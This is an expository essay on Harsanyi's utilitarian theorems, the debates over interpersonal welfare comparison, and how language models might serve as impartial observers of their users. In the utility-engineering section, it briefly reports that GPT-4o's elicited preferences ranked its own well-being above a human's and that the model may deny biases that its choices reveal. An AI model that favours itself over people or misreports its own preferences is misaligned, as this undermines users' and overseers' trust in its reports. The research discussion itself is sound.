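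Kaneko and Nzitat work out a two-stage version of the theorem. In the first stage, each person forms a moral ranking from their beliefs about what other people want. These beliefs can be false, and people may care only about their relatives or neighbours. Kaneko and Nzitat assume Pareto indifference, and that each person morally favours at least one change that benefits only that person. Each person's moral utility is then the sum of some people's utilities minus the sum of others'. People always count their own utility positively, but may count an enemy's negatively and ignore a stranger's.

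In the second stage, an impartial outsider who knows all these moral rankings combines them. Suppose Carla morally prefers p to q, Dan morally prefers p′ to q′, and everyone else is indifferent within each pair. If the two improvements are equally large on the outsider's scale, society must be indifferent between an even chance of p or q′ and an even chance of q or p′. Kaneko and Nzitat require at least one such matched pair for any two people. They also require society to prefer whatever everyone morally prefers. Society's utility is then the sum of everyone's moral utilities, scaled so that the matched improvements are equal.

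Kaneko and Nzitat admit that the existence of such an objective scale is hard to defend. They also prove that society reaches the same sum if we drop the matching condition and assume Pareto indifference and a positive response to each person's moral ranking. They take this to mean that society's ranking already contains the comparisons. If everyone has the same moral ranking, no change can count as an improvement in one person's ranking alone, so we can't determine the weights. This doesn't matter, because any positive weights then give the ranking that everyone shares.

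A more serious problem, which Kaneko and Nzitat credit to Ng, is that the two stages count some people's preferences more than once. Suppose that Ana and Ben each count only themselves, and that Finn, who is unaffected by the choice between x and y, counts himself and his friend Ana. On a common scale, Ana's utility then enters the final sum twice and Ben's once. Society prefers x by 12 to 9, but would prefer y if it counted everyone once. The outsider could avoid this by combining people's true private preferences directly, but then people's moral views would have no role.

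### When observers also disagree about probabilities

So far, everyone has used the same probabilities. Mongin objects to Pattanaik's proposal because the theorem fails if observers differ in both their utilities and their probabilities. Suppose a planned reservoir would help farmers in a drought and fishermen otherwise, at the other group's expense. Carla gives more weight to farmers and thinks a drought is 80% likely. Dan gives more weight to fishermen and thinks a drought is 20% likely. The table shows how much better or worse the reservoir is than doing nothing, according to each observer's moral utilities.

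| | Drought | No drought | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | +3 | −4 | +1.6 |
| Dan | −4 | +3 | +1.6 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both observers want the reservoir, so the Pareto principle requires society to build it. But the sum is lower with the reservoir whether or not there is a drought, so no probability of drought would justify building it. Mongin and Pivato describe this as a conflict between judging policies *ex ante*, by what people expect beforehand, and *ex post*, by the results. The two standards can agree when everyone uses the same probabilities, but not in general when people's probabilities differ. When they conflict, we can keep one standard or look for a compromise.

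Observers can give themselves different chances of being Ana or Ben without causing this problem. If they rank only states, or lotteries with stated chances, each observer's moral ranking can still meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the theorem still applies. The conflict arises over plans whose results depend on an event to which Carla and Dan assign different probabilities.

The conflict can also disappear if people are less sure of their probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who find a range of probabilities plausible. Society can give all of them positive weight only if their most plausible probabilities overlap. Suppose Carla accepts any chance of drought from 50% to 80%, and Dan any chance from 20% to 60%. At 50%, the reservoir has an expected value of −0.5 for each of them. Neither can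 now say that it is definitely better than doing nothing, so society can reject it without overriding a unanimous preference.

Observers may also be undecided about how to weigh people against each other. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent an undecided person by a set of utility functions. Such a person thinks one lottery is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had earlier shown that under the Pareto principle, each of society's utility functions must be a weighted sum of functions from the individuals' sets. But the principle still let society ignore some of the individuals' functions, even ones that everybody found plausible.

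Kurata and Nakamura add a further condition: if nobody thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, society must not think so either. Suppose Carla would multiply Ben's original numbers by anything from 1 to 2, and Dan by anything from 1.5 to 3. Factors below 2 favour x, and factors above 2 favour y. The Pareto principle alone would let society use only Dan's highest factor and choose y. The new condition rules this out, because neither observer thinks that y is at least as good as x. Society must consider every factor from 1.5 to 2, since both observers find these plausible. It may consider other factors too, but if some of them are above 2, it has to reserve judgement about x and y.

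## Whether the summed utilities measure welfare

Both of Harsanyi's theorems end with a sum of people's vNM utilities, whereas utilitarians want society to maximise the sum of people's welfare. Harsanyi treated these two sums as the same, and in the 1970s Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not shown that they were.

Carla's utilities for Ana's and Ben's positions were the square roots of their welfare, so she chose x although total welfare is higher in y. Ana and Ben might be cautious too, each with this square root as their own vNM utility. Both would then have a utility of 2 in x, while in y Ana would have 0 and Ben 3. A society that gives both people equal weight would also choose x, by 4 to 3, while a utilitarian would choose y. All the premises of both theorems can hold in this case.

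The difficulty concerns how the numbers are spaced within each life, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on how to compare Ana's scale with Ben's. In terms of welfare, this society counts Ana's loss of 4 for twice as much as Ben's gain of 5. It favours people with little welfare without giving them the absolute priority that leximin does. This kind of view, called prioritarianism, is one of utilitarianism's main rivals. If Sen is right, Harsanyi's theorems are as compatible with it as with utilitarianism.

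### Two objections and an example

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate two objections that are easy to confuse. The first is Sen's. Classical utilitarians such as Bentham and Edgeworth wanted to add up amounts of welfare, which they understood independently of risk, whereas Harsanyi's utilities only predict which lotteries people will choose. Sen complained that the observer theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum could be social welfare. In 1977 he wrote that Harsanyi's result yields "only linearity", which is a property of the formula.

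The economist John Weymark pressed the second objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). The vNM conditions concern only which of two lotteries a person prefers. Expected utility represents such preferences, but so does any increasing function of expected utility. If we squared each person's expected utility, for example, Ben would have 4 in x and 9 in y, and all his lotteries would stay in the same order. But to rank outcomes as before, society would have to sum the square roots of these numbers rather than the numbers themselves. Weymark concluded that we should attach no significance to whether society's formula is linear, because that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

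Sen objects that vNM numbers might not measure welfare, even if everyone agrees to use them. Weymark's objection doesn't require anyone to have an idea of welfare apart from preferences.

One reply to Weymark appeals to the theory of measurement. We could describe rods by the squares of their lengths, and longer rods would still get higher numbers. We use length itself because the number for two rods laid end to end is then the sum of their separate numbers. The vNM scale has a similar advantage, since the number for a lottery is the average of the numbers for its outcomes. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse, who had defended Harsanyi along such lines, had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. He still thought their proposal fell short as a normative argument. The most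 convenient scale for averaging over chances may not be the right one for deciding how much people's gains matter.

The economist John Roemer illustrates Sen's point in *Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian* (2008), a chapter in Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*. Alicia cares only about her own welfare, which is the square root of the cash she receives. In a lottery, it is the square root of the expected cash. An even chance of $0 or $100 therefore gives her a welfare of about 7.1, which is more than 5, the average of her welfare with $0 and with $100. Roemer suggests that Alicia is usually in low spirits and perks up when she has something to gamble on. She always prefers the lottery with more expected cash, so we can use the cash itself as her vNM utility. Another person, Bogdan, is exactly like her.

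Suppose an impartial observer can give Alicia and Bogdan $100 each, or give Alicia $16 and Bogdan $196. With equal weights, the observer compares average cash of $100 and $106 and chooses the unequal division. But average welfare is 10 under the equal division and 9 under the unequal one. Different weights would change the observer's choice here, but for any weights, Roemer can find other divisions on which the observer and the utilitarian disagree. He also considers the reply that the observer could choose the weights after seeing the options. Harsanyi's premises don't allow this, because the observer's preferences between lotteries over positions already determine the weights.

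A defender of Harsanyi can reply that Alicia's excitement is part of what happens to her. Winning $100 after an exciting wait is a different outcome from being handed $100, but the example treats them as the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that their theory did not allow for a special pleasure in gambling. This reply makes Roemer's example less convincing, but Sen's objection doesn't depend on that example, since Ana's and Ben's utilities differ from their welfare even though neither gets a thrill from lotteries.

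### Strength of desire

Harsanyi's main defence was that vNM utility shows how strongly a person desires each outcome. If someone accepts a large risk for a prize, the prize must be very important to them. On this view, attitudes to risk are evidence about what matters to people, and Arrow and Rawls were wrong to treat them as a mere taste for gambling.

Let m be a state in which Ben's welfare is 2.25, so that his utility is 1.5. He is then indifferent between m for certain and a coin toss between a welfare of 0 and a welfare of 9. Harsanyi would infer that the step from 0 to m matters as much to Ben as the step from m to 9. But the second step raises his welfare three times as much as the first. Someone could therefore say that Ben desires the second step three times as strongly and turns down favourable gambles because he is cautious. Ben's choices fit both descriptions. Hosoya (2023),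 in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, recounts that Luce and Raiffa warned in 1957 against reading vNM utilities as strengths of preference.

Harsanyi could ask why Ben is cautious. People who refuse a gamble usually say that losing would hurt them more than winning would help. If that is Ben's reason, his caution reflects how much the outcomes matter to him. If he dislikes suspense, the suspense belongs in the description of the outcome, like Alicia's excitement. Harsanyi's critics need a third kind of caution, which remains after we have counted everything that matters to Ben about how things turn out. It isn't obvious whether this kind of caution can exist.

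Harsanyi's published replies didn't settle whether the summed utilities measure welfare. He said Sen would have society maximise a weighted sum of vNM utilities, as a utilitarian would, while refusing to call those utilities welfare. He called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". But Sen was asking whether society maximises welfare when it maximises that sum. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves calls Harsanyi's answer a non-reply, although she takes his side for other reasons.

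### Bernoulli's hypothesis

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that we should value a gamble by the average benefit of its possible outcomes, and that an extra coin benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Broome gave the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" to the more general claim that one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person greater expected welfare. If this is true and the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for someone meets the vNM conditions, that person's vNM utility measures their welfare, up to the choice of zero and unit.

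The hypothesis concerns what is good for people, which may differ from what they prefer. Someone who refuses every gamble out of irrational fear is therefore not a counterexample. Ben is a counterexample only if having 4 for certain is better for him than an even chance of 0 or 9, although the gamble gives him 4.5 on average. At first sight this is quite plausible, because prudent people often play safe, and perhaps they should do so with their own welfare.

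In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome asked what gives amounts of good a meaning. Most of us can say that one outcome is better for Ben than another, but we need more than that to say that one improvement is three times as large as another. Broome later wrote, "I doubt we have a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative". One natural way to acquire such a concept is to weigh possible gains against possible losses, and to call a gain and a loss the same size if the gain exactly makes up for an equally likely loss. When we measure Ben's welfare this way, the steps from 0 to m and from m to 9 are equal. Bernoulli's hypothesis is then true because of what "amount" means, and we have to relabel Ben's welfare figures.

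The aggregation theorem also gives this reply some support. We might try to measure Ben's gains by the losses to Ana that they would outweigh. Under Harsanyi's premises, society weighs gains and losses between people on the same scale that each person uses to weigh risks. If two of Ben's gains count equally when he weighs risks, they also outweigh the same losses to Ana. The results of this test can differ from those of the risk test only if we reject one of the premises.

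Sen's side therefore needs a scale of welfare that comes from neither source, and Greaves finds only three proposals for one:

- **Counting steps:** if welfare is happiness, and there are only finitely many degrees of happiness between any two states of mind, we can count them. Edgeworth and Ng explored versions of this idea.
- **Measuring the brain:** if happiness turns out to depend on how fast certain neurons fire, or on the level of some hormone, we could use that physical quantity as the scale.
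- **Adding up parts of a life:** if health, housing, education and food each contribute to welfare independently of the others, we can write welfare as a sum of separate contributions. The requirement that it be such a sum fixes the scale.

The first two proposals assume that welfare consists in happiness, and nobody knows whether happiness has the properties they require. The third requires the value of each good to be independent of the others, which is rarely true in ordinary life. A large garden, for example, is worth less to someone who is too ill to leave the house. Even if one of the physical scales worked, it might not measure what matters. If ten distinguishable steps separate agony from moderate pain, and ten also separate contentment from slightly greater contentment, few people would call the two improvements equal.

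### Ranking improvements directly

Another approach takes the size of an improvement as basic. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt considered someone who can judge whether the change from y to x is a greater improvement than the change from w to z. He showed that if these judgements meet certain conditions, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that larger differences correspond to greater improvements. As with vNM utility, only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. But the judgements don't involve lotteries, so they might supply the independent concept of welfare that Sen found missing.

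In 1998 Mongin and d'Aspremont suggested using judgements about the size of improvements to defend Harsanyi. Mongin developed the idea in 2002 with an axiom that links these judgements to lotteries. Under this axiom, a coin toss between x and y is at least as good for a person as one between z and w exactly when the step from z to x is at least as large as the step from y to w. vNM utilities then measure the size of improvements, and both objections disappear. But the axiom rules out people like Ben, for whom a toss between 0 and 9 is only as good as m although the step from m to 9 is larger than the step from 0 to m. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that this begs the question. They add that most economists, and apparently Harsanyi too, connected preference so closely with choice that they would not accept a ranking of improvements as a kind of preference.

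In 1999 Harvey proved a theorem that doesn't use lotteries. If society regards two changes as equally large whenever everybody does, then society's scale is a weighted sum of the individual scales. The theorem also requires strong Pareto and a wide range of possible states. His result looks closer to classical utilitarianism than Harsanyi's theorem does. But we have no established way of discovering how a person ranks improvements, whereas we can watch people choose between gambles.

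Hosoya asked what happens if Harsanyi's and Harvey's premises both hold. Suppose that Ana's vNM utility is the square root of her utility on Alt's scale, and that society uses equal weights in both formulas. Take some improvement for Ben that adds 1 to his vNM utility. The argument has three steps:

1. Ana's vNM utility rises by 1 when her number on Alt's scale rises from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4, or from 4 to 9.
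2. By Harsanyi's formula, society must therefore count each of these three gains of Ana's as exactly equal to Ben's improvement.
3. On Alt's scale, Ana's gains are 1, 3 and 5. By Harvey's formula, Ben's improvement would have to equal all three, which is impossible.

Ana's two scales must therefore agree, apart from their zero and unit, and so must everyone else's. The proof requires enough possible states that any level of Ana's welfare can occur with any level of Ben's. Hosoya gives an example in which a fixed total is to be divided, both formulas hold, and the scales still differ.

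A defender of Harsanyi can welcome this result, because it would let us estimate the size of improvements by observing gambles. Hosoya thinks it more likely that some premise is much stronger than it looks, since the two scales come from quite different ideas. He blames Pareto indifference between lotteries. If lotteries affect only Ana, society has to rank them as she does, so society's attitude to risk on her behalf must match hers exactly. Hosoya thinks that people who act for a whole society should be more cautious than they are in their private affairs, which is incompatible with Pareto indifference.

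Fleurbaey and Mongin use a similar argument that doesn't require anyone to rank improvements. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already ranks states by the sum of people's welfare and has never thought about risk. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises. By the same reasoning as in Hosoya's example, the vNM utilities must then agree with the welfare figures. So anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises, even someone with no prior sympathy for utilitarianism, ranks states by a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal.

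The argument assumes that a utilitarian's ranking can be extended in this way, but it can't if Ana and Ben have the square-root utilities. Suppose society can give both of them a welfare of 4 for certain, or toss one coin and give both of them either 0 or 9. Each prefers certainty, which has an expected utility of 2, to the coin toss, which has 1.5. But the coin toss has a higher expected total of welfare, 9 rather than 8, so a utilitarian who maximises that total must choose it against both their preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin say it would be strange if Harsanyi did not think his own premises applied to utilitarians. This is a fair reply on Harsanyi's behalf, but Sen did not have to share that view. Fleurbaey and Mongin have shown that if utilitarianism is compatible with Harsanyi's premises, then vNM utility measures welfare, and they claim only to have answered Sen's criticism.

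### What the word "welfare" refers to

Greaves thinks this dispute is about the meaning of a word. She suggests that Harsanyi may have been an operationalist, someone who thinks a concept has content only if there is a way to measure it. Choices between gambles provide such a measurement, so he saw nothing else that "amount of welfare" could mean. Sen was closer to what she calls a primitivist, who takes a concept as basic and relies on intuition to apply it. He once wrote a dialogue in which one speaker complains that he can't relate the other's welfare numbers to observed behaviour. The second speaker replies that the numbers reflect his introspection, and that vNM numbers for imaginary choices between being different people can't be related to behaviour either.

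Greaves rejects both positions. Operationalism is too strict, because physicists can't define mass by a measurement procedure without relying on other theoretical ideas such as force. Primitivism is too lax, because if someone asks whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has ever used, the question has no answer, even if the questioner claims to know it by introspection.

"Welfare" has far more content than "blorg", but Greaves thinks that this content may not be enough to fix a scale. She compares the problem to asking whether a cubic package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to length, the area of each face or volume. We all agree about which of two packages is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't determine what "twice as big" means. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a similar suggestion about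 temperature, which people could at first only rank and later learned to measure on a scale.

If "welfare" was indeterminate in this way before the 1940s, there was no exact quantity that Harsanyi failed to connect with vNM utility. He could stipulate that "welfare" refers to something vNM utility measures, and then ask whether utilitarianism is true in this sense. A physicist who uses "mass" to mean rest mass makes a similar choice. Greaves grants that Harsanyi should have announced the stipulation, and that his theorems establish at most a weighted sum of utilities. She regards Fleurbaey and Mongin's additional welfare numbers as uninterpreted mathematics, because nothing determines what they measure.

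Her evidence that "welfare" is indeterminate is tentative. A good interpretation of a word should make most of what people say with it true or at least reasonable, and should pick out a fairly natural quantity. The vNM scale does well on the first test because it reflects how important changes are. A scale based on the brain might do better on the second. Sen's objection requires that people use "welfare" to refer to a definite quantity other than vNM utility, and she thinks this is unlikely.

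A stipulation must also fit what people already say about welfare. Greaves gives the example that a hundred dollars does more for someone on the breadline than for someone who is comfortably off. But a person who loves risk might prefer an even chance of riches or destitution to a comfortable income for certain. On the scale of that person's preferences, the step from comfort to riches is larger than the step from destitution to comfort, which is hard to reconcile with what people ordinarily say. Greaves can reply that she ranks lotteries by how good they are for people, and that this gamble is a bad one for anybody. Harsanyi cannot give this reply as easily, because his theorems start from preferences. He would have to argue that the gambler's true preferences, after full information and careful thought, would be more cautious.

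### Reading the scale off society's ranking

Some economists avoid the question of what welfare is by starting from society's choices. Binmore, and later Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo, treated the weights in Harsanyi's formula as evidence of how a social observer compares people's gains, much as Jeffrey had. But Karni and Weymark point out in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024) that the weights depend on which utility functions we use for Ana and Ben, and choosing those requires a further argument. If we square everyone's vNM numbers, as in Weymark's objection, the formula is no longer a weighted sum, so it has no such weights to interpret.

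Karni and Weymark present their choice of scale as a moral judgement. They give each person 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best, and define strength of preference by differences on this scale. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's welfare can range from 0 to 9, so that their vNM utility ranges from 0 to 3. For Ana, x is as good as a two-thirds chance of her best outcome, and y is her worst, so her preference for x has a strength of 2/3. Ben's utility on the new scale is 2/3 in x and 1 in y, so his preference for y has a strength of 1/3. Karni and Weymark add to Harsanyi's axioms the requirement that society be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everybody else is indifferent. Society must then rank states by the sum of the 0-to-1 utilities, so it chooses x by 4/3 to 1.

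This answers the objection Weymark raised in 1991, because he and Karni don't claim that vNM utility measures an existing quantity. They adopt Mongin's 1994 position that only a normative claim can make vNM utilities the intensities that count for society. They also acknowledge that their scale treats people as equally capable of welfare even if they aren't. The numbers therefore represent how much society has decided each gain should count, and can't be used to tell whether Ben would actually gain more than Ana would lose.

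### What each side must deny

Suppose there are enough possible states to combine any level of welfare for Ana with any level for Ben. The following four claims can't then all be true:

1. Ana's and Ben's vNM utilities are the square roots of their welfare.
2. Society's preferences between lotteries meet the vNM conditions.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, and if everyone prefers one of them, society does too.
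4. Society should rank states by the sum of welfare.

Harsanyi rejects the first claim. He must say that 4 and 9 never measured Ana's and Ben's welfare, and that nobody can have reason to be cautious about welfare itself. In the inheritance example, where Ben was more cautious than Ana, Harsanyi must also say that the first third of the money gives Ben a larger share of his total benefit than it gives Ana of hers. That may be true, but Harsanyi can't learn it by asking how happy the money makes them, because he takes their choices between gambles to settle how much they benefit.

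A utilitarian who keeps the original welfare figures has to reject the second or third claim. If she maximises the expected total, she will toss the coin that leaves Ana and Ben both with 0 or both with 9, although each would rather have 4 for certain. She might answer that she is responsible for the amount of welfare, not for indulging people's caution. But then she can't use Harsanyi's theorems to support her view, because she rejects either a premise they share or the Pareto condition that the second one requires.

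Someone who rejects the fourth claim and keeps the others can let society add up the square roots of welfare and so favour the worse off. But the third claim makes how much society favours them depend on people's attitudes to risk. If Ana and Ben stopped being cautious, so that their vNM utilities equalled their welfare, a society with equal weights would have to switch from x to y, even though Ana would still have nothing in y. Anyone who thinks justice requires giving priority to the worse off, whatever people's attitudes to risk, must therefore also reject the second or third claim. Sen had doubts about the second because he didn't accept that the independence condition should apply to society.

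Greaves denies that the first claim is definitely true or false. She has to maintain that our knowledge of welfare before Harsanyi didn't settle whether Ben's step from m to 9 is larger than his step from 0 to m. If she is right, the choice between x and y doesn't depend on which scale we call welfare. Anyone who accepts the second and third claims and gives Ana's and Ben's square-root utilities equal weight must choose x.

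## An AI system as the observer of its users

Harsanyi's observer has to know how every member of society ranks every option, which no human being could. A computer system might come closer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. If someone supplies a description of Ana, a language model can produce the answers she might give to a survey, and it can do the same for Ben and for millions of other users. To act as the observer, a system would have to:

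1. learn how each user ranks his or her own options,
2. judge which of two users is better off,
3. measure different users' gains and losses in a common unit, and
4. give every user equal weight.

Neither Harsanyi nor Arrow discussed AI. A forum post has applied Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to AI, and chatbot training already combines many people's preferences. Treating a language model as the observer in his impartial observer theorem is an inference from the theory.

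### Predicting a user's answers

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a language model that imitates a particular person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two early successes. Twins built from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did when they took the survey again. Twins of over 2,000 other people, built from their answers to more than 500 questions, reached 88%.

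Peng and colleagues invited the second group back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 different amounts of information about each person and compared its answers with the person's own.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
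| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a share of the answer scale. By this measure, 500 answers told the model hardly more than age, income, religion and a few other facts. The correlation matters more to an observer, because it shows how well the model can tell which people will give higher answers to the same question. It rose with more information but remained weak. (The 0.50 for couples who predicted each other's opinions isn't comparable, since it was a correlation across statements and not across people.)

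Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how accuracy can be high when the correlation is low. Most people's answers are close to the average answer, so a model that predicts the average for everybody will rarely be far off. In four datasets, they compared language models with a rule that predicts the average of other people's answers. The rule did better every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

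They then asked how much of a person's departure from the average anyone could predict. In one dataset, the same people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around the average was stable, and the rest was random. Only a small part of the stable variation came from some people giving higher answers in general. Most came from how a person responds to particular questions, as when someone cares a great deal about noise and very little about food. The language model recovered about a tenth of this larger part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

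Better models may narrow this gap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in these comparisons, did no better than GPT-4.1 on the new studies. In both cases where researchers trained a model further on people's answers, it then recovered less of what was particular to each person. A simple statistical method that also learned from other participants' answers to each question explained about twice as much as the language model did, so people's records probably contain information that the model didn't use.

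The type of question also matters. In the dataset with repeated answers, the model did far better on ten questions about people's support for policies than on 29 other questions. That is encouraging for an observer who must rank social states, but Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions than on others.

Accuracy also varies between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Better information may help, since *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that the interview-based twins had smaller gaps in accuracy between groups than models given only people's demographics. If the pattern persists, though, the system would be least accurate about many of the people who are likely to be worst off.

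An AI observer would also tend to underestimate how badly off the worst-off people are. The AI twins' answers varied less than people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Given the weak correlation and the typical loss of spread in these studies, someone 10 points below average on a 100-point scale would usually be predicted to be only one or two points below it. This would affect leximin most, because it depends on finding the people at the very bottom.

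Outsiders also cannot easily notice when a simulated twin is wrong. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), people picked the most convincing reply from a mixture of real and simulated ones. Strangers chose some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real person's, but acquaintances chose the real person's most often. The test is only suggestive because it had just five strangers and seven acquaintances.

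### What perfect prediction would leave open

Suppose that a future system predicts every user's choices without error. It would know that Ana prefers x and Ben prefers y, so it could satisfy the acceptance principle. But, as with Carla and Dan, that principle wouldn't determine how to rank Ana's positions against Ben's.

If the system could also predict users' choices between gambles, it could infer each user's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but these would still have no common unit. To add up the utilities of a million users, it would have to fix 999,999 ratios between their units, and even a perfect record of the users' choices contains no evidence about those ratios.

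The system could also predict what Ana would say if asked whether she would rather be Ben. It would then have a million rankings of positions, one from each user, and would have to combine them, which is the problem Greaves and Lederman studied. Like the Banker and the Shoemaker, the users could disagree, so comparisons of their welfare would have to come from something other than their rankings. In a language model, they would come from its training text and the choices of the company that trained it.

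### Trade-offs between lives

Language models do produce comparisons between people when someone forces them to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

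Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. The larger the difference in average utility, the more reliably the model chooses the better outcome. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, these utilities correctly predicted 92% of choices that the researchers had not used to estimate them.

To compare groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues varied how many lives from each country were at stake. They found that a logarithmic curve usually fitted well:

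U(N lives from country C) = a ln N + b,

where a and b depend on the country. If two countries have the same a but different b, the number of lives from one that matches a single life from the other is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Its choices also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If someone asks it directly, the same model may deny that it ranks nationalities.

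The logarithmic utility curve makes these ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. On this curve, saving ten people instead of one adds as much utility as saving 1,000 instead of 100, so a modest difference between countries becomes a large ratio of lives. The curve also conflicts with Harsanyi's formula. If each person gains equally from being saved, an impartial observer who adds up utilities should count the thousandth life as much as the first, but on this curve it adds roughly a thousandth as much.

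A critic who reran the experiment with the published code thought the prompts were ambiguous because they asked which of two outcomes was better, such as people of one nationality or another being saved from a terminal illness, without saying that the people in the other option would die. A model could take this as a question about which news was more welcome. When the critic added who would die, the number of American lives per Japanese life fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and the number of Christian lives per atheist life from 5.9 to 1.4. Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, describes the original study as implying a ratio of roughly 20 to 1 between Nigerian and American lives. In the critic's rerun, that ratio was about 12 to 1 with the original wording and 2 to 1 with the new wording.

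The study's first author replied that the prompts were meant to ask about news, and that letting models reason before they answer brings the ratios much closer to one. Mazeika and colleagues had also found that GPT-4o's rankings changed little with the language, the punctuation or the labels of the options. The critic's results are consistent with this, since the order of the nationalities he reported stayed the same and only the ratios changed. A rule that adds up gains and losses, however, depends on the ratios.

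Such a ratio is also hard to interpret. If a model favours saving a person from one country, this could reflect a belief that the person would gain more, for example by living longer, or a greater moral weight on that person's gains. The choices show only the product of the two, just as Harsanyi's aggregation theorem doesn't separate a person's weight from the scale of their utility. A developer who wants to remove an unfair weight but keep a correct belief about who would gain more can't tell from the choices alone which one to adjust.

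Later models' choices have been just as consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking predicted on average 94% of the choices that seven models made among religions, animals, countries or policies. But a consistent ranking can still be wrong, and agreement between models is weak evidence that it is right. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. Models that learn from the same source come to agree whether or not the source is right, as do people who share a culture in Binmore's account.

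### Money and pooled ratings as common units

Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit, since a system could estimate how much each user would pay for each option. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, written descriptions of what a user wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They then asked how much the user would pay for a single item, and how far the price of one offer would have to change for the user to like it as much as another.

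Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $300 for a room that costs $200 and up to $380 for one that costs $250. The first room is worth $100 more to the user than its price and the second $130 more, so the second could cost another $30 before the user became indifferent between them. If the model is asked directly what price change would make the user indifferent and answers that the second room would have to be $20 cheaper, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

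Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and they clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 12.5%. No single set of dollar values could explain all of any one model's answers. The best-fitting values missed by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people also answer inconsistently, so the models may have done no worse than their users would have.

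Even consistent dollar values wouldn't be enough. If Ana is poor, she may be able to pay only $40 to keep x, while Ben, who is rich, would pay $500 for y. A system that adds up dollars will choose y even if Ana's loss is far greater than Ben's gain. To correct for this, it would have to know how much a dollar is worth to each of them, which is the comparison that money was supposed to replace.

Chatbot training already uses another unit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers that a model has produced. Developers fit a single reward function to all these judgements and train the model to produce answers with a high reward. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption about how people choose, which is that the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected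 utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For two options, this gives

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(x) − U(y)))).

If developers set β = 1 for every rater, one unit of utility is the difference at which a rater chooses the better option about 73% of the time. This puts all raters on a common scale, although nobody has compared their welfare.

Suppose Ana chooses x over y in 95% of trials, and Ben, who is careless and often presses the wrong button, chooses y in 80%. The formula puts the difference between x and y at 2.9 for Ana and 1.4 for Ben. Her loss from y then seems about twice as large as his gain, but only because she paid more attention. If the developers instead fit one function to all the answers, x wins with 57.5% of the votes. A rater who supplies more judgements also counts for more, unless the developers correct for it.

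If every rater answers without error, however, their answers don't show how strong their preferences are. A mild preference for x and a desperate one for y each count as one vote. If each of the nine jurors who ranked p, q and r in a circle compares every pair once, the best-fitting rewards depend on how many comparisons each option wins. Since p and q win ten each and r wins seven, p and q tie, although six of the nine jurors prefer p to q. Scoring options by the comparisons they win is the Borda rule, which Greaves and Lederman rejected as a way to compare welfare.

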